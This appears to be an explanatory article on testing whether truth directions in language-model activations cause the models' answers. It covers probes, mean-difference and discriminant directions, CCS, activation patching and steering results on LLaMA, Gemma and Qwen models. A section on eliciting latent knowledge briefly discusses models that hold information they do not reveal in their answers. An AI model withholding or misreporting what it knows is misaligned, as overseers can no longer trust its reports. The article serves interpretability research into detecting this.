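# Steering along truth directions to test whether they cause a language model's answers

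## The question the experiment answers and how it is set up

A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes a text, and researchers can often tell from those numbers whether a statement in the text is true. This does not show that the model uses this signal to produce its answers. Steering along a truth direction tests whether it does. The researcher changes the signal while the model runs, so that the signal for a false statement matches that of a true one, and then checks the model's answers. If the model relies on the signal, its answers should change, and the researcher can predict which ones; otherwise, they should stay the same.

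The running example is "The city of Chicago is in Canada," a false statement from *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023). Without intervention, a model should label it false. The aim of the experiment is to make the same model treat the statement as true without changing its wording.

### Activations, probes and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that learns by predicting how a text continues. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream.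 An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and in the models discussed here it usually has several thousand entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

A mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The full stop after "Canada" has its own activation at every layer, and that activation can therefore carry information about the whole sentence.

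A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, save the activations, and fit weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. The probes here are linear, so they multiply each entry of the activation vector h by its weight in w and add the results to get the score w·h. The weights also form a vector, so they define a direction in activation space. A truth direction is one along which true and false statements separate. The simplest to compute is the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, but there are several other ways to compute one.

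### Reading a signal and using it

According to Millière, the main worry about probes is that they show only correlations. The activations may contain information that does not affect the output. Or the probe may have learned its own pattern from the labelled examples, in which case the model may not represent the property at all.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for information that a model contains but does not use, in a setting simple enough to check. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly requires knowing which opening bracket is still unmatched. They could read the nesting depth (how many brackets are open at a given point) from the residual stream, but removing the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets.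 Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position. The model may still make some use of the readable information, since further interventions suggested that the attention step draws on it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, and broke its direction down into smaller features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of simpler parts. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 of the two rankings had only 22 features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the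 model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The original probe direction does influence the model's answers, but these results suggest that a fair amount of what a truth probe reads has little effect on them.

The mismatch is starker in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), where a linear probe recovered the truth value perfectly, yet small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect in two arms of the experiment. Larger pushes might still have an effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where replacing some activations flips the prediction even though probes recover little about the count from them. Even when a direction is good for both probing and steering, it may not be the best for both. In three recent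 language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the direction that reads truthfulness best is not the one that steers it best.

Accuracy figures cannot show whether a model uses the truth signal that probes find in its activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. The model may not use the signal, or it may use it but be influenced more by something else, such as how often a popular misconception appears in the training text. The 40-point gap fits both explanations equally well, so a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the answers change.

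### Cases where nobody can check the answer

Much of the interest in this question comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means extracting information that a model has but may not reveal in its answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that considers the problem central to AI safety, sees the difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The standard illustration, used in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show. Sometimes it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is, and sometimes that a thief will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay. The predicted footage is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information inside the system. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes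 how a tool for extracting that information can go wrong. A "direct translator" reports what the system predicts will really happen. The tool may instead be a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person watching the screen would give and so agrees with the direct translator as long as the footage is accurate.

Researchers can check a probe's accuracy when they know the right answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests linear probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The probes usually recovered the models' latent knowledge regardless of their output. In the vault example, nobody knows the right answers, so a probe can't be checked this way.

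A researcher can predict what a causal test should show without knowing where the diamond is. If a probe has found the state that encodes whether the model treats the diamond as still in place, changing that state should change the answers that depend on it and leave the others alone. The test has two limits. It gives evidence about whether the model uses the state, but a model can rely heavily on a state that is wrong about the world. Pushing along a direction that encodes what an onlooker would believe might also change the answers. Researchers therefore use random or rival directions as controls, pushing equally hard along these and the truth direction and comparing the effects.

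### The push

The operation is an addition:

h′ = h + αθ

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, θ is the truth direction, and α is the steering strength, the multiple of θ that the researcher adds to h. The later layers run as usual on h′ instead of h. The model's weights do not change, so without the added vector the model behaves as before.

In a toy example, an activation has two entries, the first for truth and the second for topic. A false statement has the activation (−1, 3), and the direction from false to true is (2, 0). Adding this direction, scaled by α = 1, gives (1, 3), which has the same topic and the opposite truth value. Real activations have thousands of entries, and they may not encode truth separately from other information.

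Only the model's output can show whether a push worked. The probe's own score can't, because adding αθ to the activation h changes the score from w·h to w·h + α(w·θ), whether or not any later layer responds. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its score about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped far fewer answers.

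The formula leaves four things to choose, and Marks and Tegmark chose one of them, the token, by experiment. They gave the model a few labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and prepared a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the last statement true. They then ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time copying in a single activation from the Toronto run, and recorded how far the model's preference moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The copied activations mattered in three places. Those over the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the very end of the prompt encode the prediction itself. The third group lay between them, over the statement's last token and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark took this group to encode the truth of the whole statement, and they push there. A push at the name might change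 the city, and a push at the end might only make the word TRUE more likely.

The choice of layer also matters a good deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that activations at early layers seem to capture surface features of the text, which can be mistaken for truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that probes for truth are often most accurate at middle layers. But steering can fail at a layer where a probe works well. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe could read five families of factual concepts at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked only at late layers such as layer 22. Failing to steer the model at one layer is therefore weak evidence that it does not use the signal. Trying many layers and reporting the best risks finding an effect by luck. Sadeghi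 and Becker chose their layer in advance, at a little under half the model's depth, and then checked the choice against about nine others.

With θ pointing from false to true, a positive α pushes towards true and a negative α towards false. Marks and Tegmark try both, adding the direction to false statements and subtracting it from true ones. If the model uses the direction as a truth signal, the two pushes should move its verdict in opposite ways. If a push merely disrupts the model, there is no reason to expect its effect to reverse with the sign, so trying both helps tell the two cases apart.

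Strength is the hardest of the four to compare across experiments, because raw numbers do not carry over from one model to another. By Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, the average variance of an activation entry within a class of examples is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A push that would swamp the first would hardly register in the second. Directions differ in length too, so the same α can mean pushes of different size even within one model, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers have settled on various yardsticks:

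- Marks and Tegmark scale θ so that, by the probe's score, adding it once turns the average false statement into the average true one.
- Li and colleagues measure the push in standard deviations of the activations along the direction.
- Sadeghi and Becker make it proportional to the length of the activation, and compare directions at the strength where each disturbs the model's predictions on neutral text equally.
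- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) scales the direction to 5% of the average activation length and varies α from −5 to 5, so the strongest push is a quarter of that length.

### Pushing on a statement and pushing on an answer

"Steering for truth" refers to two different experiments. In a statement push, the researcher steers only at the tokens of one statement, to make the model treat it as true or false. In an answer push, the researcher steers while the model writes its answer, to make the answer more or less truthful whatever the question.

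The two hypotheses predict opposite results on the running example. A statement push towards true, applied over "Chicago is in Canada", should lead the model to label the statement TRUE. An answer push towards truthfulness should leave the label at FALSE, the truthful answer, or make the model more confident of it. If the model is then asked which country Chicago is in, it should answer Canada under the statement push, provided it carries the altered verdict over, and the United States under the answer push. A result that confirms one hypothesis can therefore refute the other, so a report that "steering towards truth worked" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which push the researchers made.

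The methods also use different data to find their directions. Marks and Tegmark use only declarative statements and treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value. Li and colleagues, whose method is an answer push, fit their directions on such question-and-answer pairs. They add their vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism, for every token the model generates. This amounts to adding one constant vector per layer to the residual stream, so the formula above still describes it.

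*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests truth directions on 1,024 factual questions by adding a direction, scaled by α = −2, to a constant term inside layer 15 of a Llama model. A constant term acts on every token, so the change affects the model's processing of the question as well as the answer. The experiment can therefore test whether the model's truthfulness changes, but it cannot show that the model has changed its verdict on any particular statement.

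### The four steps of the test

For the Chicago statement, the complete test runs as follows.

1. Find a direction, using activations from statements whose truth is known. It is best to leave Chicago out of them, and better still to use statements on other subjects.
2. Push: run the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and add αθ at the statement's last token and full stop, at the chosen layer.
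3. Read the target answer, by comparing the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE after "This statement is:" with and without the push.
4. Read the related and unrelated answers. A paraphrase should move with the statement and its negation against it, while the model's verdict on "Paris is in France" should stay put.

A change is coherent if it fits all the predictions in the fourth step. A side effect is any change in the output that the hypothesis does not predict, such as a new verdict on Paris. The third step is by far the easiest to pass, because any push that makes the word TRUE more likely will pass it. Such a push would also make TRUE more likely for "Chicago is not in Canada", where the hypothesis predicts FALSE.

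## Finding a truth direction to push along

The test starts from a truth direction, and researchers have several formulas for computing one from the same activations. The resulting probes often classify statements about equally well, but their directions can differ a great deal, and so can the effects of pushing along them. Marks and Tegmark found that the mean-difference direction changed a model's verdicts more than the alternatives did in seven of eight comparisons, although all the probes had similar accuracy. A researcher who uses the wrong formula may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the truth signal.

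### Directions from labelled statements

Most linear probes come from logistic regression. The researcher subtracts the average activation from each activation h, which gives a centred activation h̃, and converts the score w·h̃ into a probability:

p(true | h) = σ(w·h̃), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. Training adjusts the weights w to make the average of the following loss as small as possible, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

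−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is 0.11 when a true statement is given a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it is given 0.1. The fitted w is used as the truth direction. But the loss depends only on the scores, so training can produce any w that separates true statements from false ones well, whether or not activations move along w when a statement changes from false to true.

The mean difference needs no training. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the average activations on true and false statements, it is

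Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This formula ignores how widely the activations scatter around the two averages. The covariance-adjusted discriminant, also known as Fisher's linear discriminant, takes the scatter into account:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation varies among statements of the same class and how the entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ divides each entry of Δμ by its variance. This gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

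If the activations of both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the discriminant's score separates the classes as well as any score can, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data. But real activations have thousands of entries, often more than there are labelled statements. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when there are more entries than statements, a logistic probe with little penalty on large weights tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The discriminant therefore only approximates the probes that researchers usually train.

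### A direction from unlabelled pairs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, answer each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and record the model's activations on both. For the running example, the pair would be "Is Chicago in Canada? Yes" and "Is Chicago in Canada? No". One of the two must be right, and the researcher does not need to know which. The probe gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, write out the loss, which CCS averages over all pairs:

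L = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is small. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. If the probe assigns both answers a 0.9 probability of being true, the loss is 1.45.

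Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss at 0.01, which is why CCS needs no labels. For the same reason, the loss doesn't show which end of the direction stands for true, so anyone who wants to steer needs other information, such as a few labelled statements, to know which way to push.

A more serious difficulty is that the two versions differ in more than truth. One contains "Yes" and the other "No", and a probe that detected only this word would satisfy both terms. CCS removes the difference in wording before training, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge either. Schouten and colleagues describe a theorem by Farquhar and colleagues showing that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss. A probe might track what people commonly believe, or what a person mentioned in the text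 believes. Labels reduce this risk but do not remove it if the other property matches truth throughout the training set.

### Why a good classifier tilts away from the mean difference

Even with correct labels and no misleading correlation, the direction that best classifies statements may not be the one along which truth changes. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and another feature, say how famous the city is, lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Fame then affects any score measured along the truth direction, so a statement about Paris scores higher than one about a small town whether or not it is true. Logistic regression can reduce its loss by turning w until fame hardly affects the score. This improves classification, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The mean difference still does if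 fame is unrelated to truth, because fame then has the same average in both classes and cancels out.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let the within-class covariance be diag(4, 0.25). Among statements of the same class, the first entry then has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. Let the mean difference be (2, 0.5). The discriminant divides each entry by its variance:

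w = (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2)

The mean difference points mostly along the first entry and the discriminant mostly along the second. A standard measure of how well a direction separates the classes is d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

d′ = (w·Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw)

This gives 4.25/4.01 = 1.06 for the mean difference and 2/1.41 = 1.41 for the discriminant, so the discriminant is clearly the better probe. If the scores are Gaussian, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one 77% of the time along the mean difference and 84% along the discriminant.

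The order reverses for pushing, where the mean difference Δμ works better than the discriminant. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 2/4.25 = 0.47, so a push of length 1 along the discriminant moves the activation only 0.47 along Δμ. The rest of the push is at right angles to Δμ, a direction in which the averages of true and false statements do not differ.

In statistical terms, w is a filter, the weights for reading truth off an activation, and Δμ is a pattern, the average difference in activations between false and true statements. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the discriminant w by the covariance of the activations gives the mean difference Δμ, up to a scale factor. Probing requires the filter. Steering requires the pattern if later layers respond to the differences that true and false statements normally produce, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

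Marks and Tegmark set the length of each push by the probe's own score, which can exaggerate the contrast between the two directions. In the example, the discriminant gives the second entry so much weight that a push of only (0.24, 0.94) raises the average false statement to the average true score. This push covers 22% of the distance between the class averages along Δμ, whereas the mean-difference push covers all of it. Some of the mean difference's advantage in their experiments may therefore come from a longer push. A fairer comparison would equalise something other than the probe's score.

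### Probing and pushing along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker equalise the disturbance of neutral text, which they measure as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 ordinary Wikipedia sentences. They also compare a whole range of directions running from the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every entry. A small λ barely changes the covariance adjustment, but as λ grows, the differences between the variances matter less and w_λ turns toward the mean difference. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 2.125, and setting λ = τ turns the direction most of the way to the mean difference, with a cosine of 0.95 between them. Real activations need some λ in any case, because a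 covariance matrix has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer examples than each activation vector has entries.

They tested 14 directions from this family in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, they computed the directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and evaluated them on the other half. They measured how well each direction works as a probe by its AUROC, the share of cases in which a random true answer scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is chance). To measure steering, they added the direction from the last token of the prompt onwards (an answer push) and recorded how much this changed the log-likelihood margin between the correct answer and the most likely incorrect one.

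Probing worked best near λ = τ in all three models, with an AUROC of about 0.96, but steering worked best much closer to the mean difference. At equal disturbance, the best probe direction moved the answer margin only 21% as far as the mean difference in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. In Llama, the mean difference raised the margin by 0.33, making the correct answer about 1.4 times as likely relative to its closest rival. The best probe direction raised it by 0.07. No direction in the family steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% threshold Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

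A direction can be almost useless as a probe and still steer a model. In Gemma, the mean-difference direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, not far above chance, yet pushing along it raised the margin by 0.56. A researcher who discarded directions with poor accuracy before steering would have missed this one.

The angle between the directions explains much of the result, as it does in the two-dimensional example. Towards the probe end of the family, the cosine to the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on disturbance allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering curves from these two quantities by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ matters. The predicted curves had the right shape, correlating at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones, but their size was less accurate, particularly in Gemma, where the best probe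 direction steered about twice as strongly as predicted.

The gap between the two optima held across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in the three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment in restaurant and shop reviews, which makes 60 combinations. For each one, they found the group of directions that were statistically indistinguishable from the best probe, and the group that were statistically indistinguishable from the best steering direction. The steering group lay closer to the mean difference in 59 combinations, and in 55 of those the two groups did not overlap. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where pushing along the mean difference did not improve truthfulness at all. The result also held when the allowed disturbance ranged from a quarter to four times the original, and in all four cases where a method that rotates activations instead of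 adding to them could be compared at the same disturbance.

### When the probe and the push see the same text

One possible explanation for the gap is that, in the main experiment, the probe's input contained only a question and an answer, while the steering prompt also began with an instruction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control without the instruction, using the same template for both probing and steering. The table gives the effect of the mean difference on the answer margin, and the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of that effect.

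| Model | Mean difference, main texts | λ = τ, share of that effect | Mean difference, matched texts | λ = τ, share of that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 21% | 0.25 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.51 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.56 | 64% | 0.19 | 130% |

In all three models and for both concepts, the best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. But in Gemma, the probe direction now steered better than the mean difference, largely because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. A direction between the two steered better than either. The evidence is therefore strong that the best steering and probing directions differ, but weaker that the mean difference is always the best direction to push along. The control also leaves one mismatch, because the directions come from the last token of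 the answer but the push begins before the answer.

The results for sentiment depend on the texts in the same way. With the main texts, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. With matched texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

These experiments measure a margin, and a larger margin does not necessarily change the model's answer. The truthfulness results also come from a single dataset, which supplied both the directions and the test questions. The probes were computed with the formula for w_λ, so the 21 to 64% figure may not hold exactly for a probe trained by logistic regression.

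### Carrying a direction into another model

Probes and pushes also behave differently when researchers move them between models. The activations of two models usually differ in length, and their entries do not correspond. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B, using neutral text, and a separate map N from B back to A. A push is a difference between two activations, so it goes forward through M:

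δ_B = Mδ_A

A probe is a rule for scoring an activation. To use A's probe on model B, one can translate B's activation into A's space and score it there, which gives w_A·(Nh_B). The same score results from using these weights directly in B:

w_B = Nᵀw_A

For truthfulness, probes transferred between models kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred mean differences kept 44 to 69% of the steering effect. Across truthfulness and sentiment, steering lost more than probing in 11 of the 12 transfers.

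AUROC somewhat overstates the probes' performance because it changes little near its maximum. On the d′ scale, the probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance, which is still more than steering kept in all six truthfulness transfers and in nine of the 12 transfers overall. Steering may have lost some of its effect because the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

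Probes and pushes need different maps to carry them from one model to another. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, mapped as a push, steered Llama and Qwen at 62% and 69% of the strength of their own mean differences. The same vector had a slightly negative effect in both models when it was mapped as if it were a probe. A researcher who borrows a probe from another model and adds it to the activations could therefore get a null result even though a suitable push exists.

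### Layer, task and instructions

Each of these formulas gives a direction for one layer, one set of statements and one prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi examine how well such directions carry over to other layers, statements and prompts. They trained logistic probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, on statements that ranged from single facts about cities to counting and arithmetic. They did not steer the models or study the models' answers, so their results are evidence about whether a direction tracks truth but don't show whether the model uses it.

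In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring the false ones above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. To trace the change, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions, one that tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains "not" and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

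Marks and Tegmark suggest that such early directions may encode how closely two things are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence linking them contains "not". Steering can test whether a direction encodes truth or association. "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true, so adding a truth direction at its full stop should leave the verdict at TRUE. Adding an association direction should make Chicago and Canada seem to belong together and move the verdict towards FALSE. Without "not" in the sentence, both directions push the verdict towards TRUE, so a test that uses only affirmative sentences cannot distinguish them.

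Changing the training data partly solves this problem. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from statements together with their negations, so that a feature such as association correlates positively with truth in one half of the data and negatively in the other. Text probability follows the same pattern, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 on their city statements and −0.63 on the negated versions. Such features largely cancel in a balanced mixture, and probes trained on the mixture generalized better to new kinds of statement.

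The best layer also depends on the task. Probes for simple facts reached nearly their full accuracy in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting items in a list needed much later layers. Some directions did not carry over to other tasks. A probe trained on statements about whether exactly two listed cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A direction fitted to city facts is therefore a poor choice for pushing on an arithmetic claim, and its failure there would be little evidence about whether the model tracks the truth of sums.

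Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. But when they dropped "Answer:" and read the activation at the statement's full stop, the direction stayed close to the one from bare statements, even with the question in front. Most of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation at a later token, where the model is about to respond. This makes a direction from bare statements a reasonable choice for pushing at the statement's full stop, but a poor one for pushing where the answer begins.

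Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements on Llama, the best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering along the mean difference raised the answer margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but by 0.011 at layer 28. They allowed different amounts of disturbance at the two layers, so the comparison is rough, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

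Steering worked best at layer 10, which is within the range of layers where the city probes of Poulis and colleagues reversed on negated statements in the same model. The two experiments used different texts and token positions, so the directions may have little in common. Still, the direction may not represent truth in general at the layer where steering has the largest effect. A careful way to choose a layer is to keep only those where the direction classifies negated statements correctly, then look among them for one where steering has an effect.

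### What a failed push can mean

If a push has no effect, the model may not use the truth signal, or the researcher may have pushed along a probe's weights, which can be mostly perpendicular to the difference between true and false statements. In Llama, pushing along the best probe's weights had about a fifth of the effect of pushing along the mean difference at the same disturbance, and random variation could hide an effect of that size in a small experiment. This could explain the null results in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which came from small pushes along a fitted direction.

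Before concluding that the model does not use the signal, a researcher should at least try the mean difference, computed from similar prompts at the layer and token where the push is applied. Because the mean difference did poorly in Gemma with matched texts, one or two intermediate directions are also worth trying. These should be chosen in advance or on separate data, since the best of several attempts can succeed by luck. If all of these directions fail at several layers, and at strengths that visibly affect the model's other output, the case against a linear truth signal becomes much stronger. The model could still encode truth nonlinearly or across several tokens, and adding a single vector would miss it.

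## Flipping the model's verdict on a single statement

The standard example of a statement push is an experiment that Marks and Tegmark published in October 2023. They steered two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, one with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 70 billion. They tried to make the models label wrong translations of Spanish words TRUE and correct ones FALSE, using directions computed from text unrelated to Spanish.

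### Choosing the place by activation patching

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to steer. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, recomputed the activations in later layers that depended on it, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

Patching shows where the model holds information that affects the verdict, but not what that information is. A copied activation carries every difference between the two runs at that point, including which city the statement names. There is little doubt about what the activations at the end of the prompt hold, because the model's output step converts them directly into words such as "true" and "TRUE". For the statement's last token and full stop, Marks and Tegmark inferred the content from the effect on the verdict and from the position, since the model has processed the whole statement by then.

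The location is less certain for the 70-billion-parameter model. In that model, the full stop carried information about the whole statement when the statement was about cities, but not when it was about Spanish words, and the steering experiment uses statements about Spanish words. The full stop carried this information for both kinds of statement in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### One direction, added many times

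Steering is more specific than patching because the researcher adds the same vector to every statement. Marks and Tegmark computed this vector from statements with no labelled examples before them and no request for a verdict. If they had computed it where the model is about to answer, it could simply encode the word TRUE.

With μ₀ and μ₁ again standing for the average false and true activations, their rule for the length of the push is, for a probe with weights w:

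w·(μ₀ + θ) = w·μ₁

Since θ has to point along w, the solution is

θ = [(w·Δμ) / (w·w)] w

For the mean-difference probe, w is Δμ, so the fraction equals 1 and θ = Δμ. For any other probe, θ is the part of Δμ along w.

However, the experiment adds θ more than once. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reran part of the study on the 13-billion-parameter model in *MURANO*, a software framework for experiments of this kind. They added θ at two token positions around the full stop, in each of layers 8 to 14. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so they accumulate. If the layers in between neither amplify nor counteract them, the activation at each token has moved by 7θ by layer 14. A successful flip therefore doesn't show that a single shift of θ, the difference between the average false statement and the average true one, is enough to change the verdict.

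### Measuring how far the verdict moves

The test statements have the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." Half give the correct translation, and half give a random English word from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous cases by hand. Each prompt contains two labelled examples, followed by the test statement and "This statement is:".

The verdict score D is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over many statements. Let D_T be the score for true statements and D_F the score for false ones, both without a push, and let a prime mark the score after a push. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) divides the change by the original gap between true and false statements:

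NIE (false to true) = (D_F′ − D_F) / (D_T − D_F)

NIE (true to false) = (D_T − D_T′) / (D_T − D_F)

Suppose a model scores +0.8 on true statements and −0.8 on false ones, and adding the direction raises the score for false statements to +0.56. The score has moved by 1.36 of the 1.6 separating false statements from true ones, so the NIE is 0.85. An NIE of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The NIE can exceed 1 if adding the direction makes false statements score higher than true ones.

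The NIE compares averages, so it does not measure the share of statements whose label flipped. In the example, every false statement might have moved to +0.56, or 85% might have moved to +0.8 while the other 15% stayed at −0.8, which gives the same average. An average can also move with few or no flips. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering along directions specific to one domain of truth had a small positive effect (+0.05 on average), which the paper attributes to greater confidence in answers that were already correct.

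Values near 0.5 need particular care. A push that garbled the prompt so badly that neither TRUE nor FALSE was likely would bring D close to 0. In the example this gives an NIE of 0.5 in both directions, although the model has not changed its mind about anything. Adding the two NIEs together helps to detect this:

NIE (false to true) + NIE (true to false) = 1 + (D_F′ − D_T′) / (D_T − D_F)

The sum exceeds 1 only if false statements pushed towards true end up with a higher score than true statements pushed towards false. It is 1 if the pushes only erase the difference in score, and 2 if they swap the verdicts completely.

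### Results on Spanish translations

The table shows the NIEs for directions from two of Marks and Tegmark's training sets. One contains city statements and their negations, and the other contains likely and unlikely text with no factual statements.

| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
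| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, steering along the mean difference from city statements nearly swaps the verdicts, with a sum of 1.82. The city statements contain no Spanish and no translations, so the direction must capture something that the two kinds of statement share. The logistic direction has a sum of only 0.85. When it was used to push false statements toward true and true statements toward false, the model still scored the false ones lower on average. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that weights that work well in a probe can work poorly for steering.

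Adding negations to the city statements slightly raised the mean difference's NIEs, from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. A direction trained on numerical comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" reached 0.71 and 0.79. When Marks and Tegmark added the matching "smaller than" statements, the probe became more accurate on Spanish translations, but the mean difference's NIEs fell to 0.26 and 0.53. They call this surprising and do not explain it. The 70-billion-parameter model showed no such drop.

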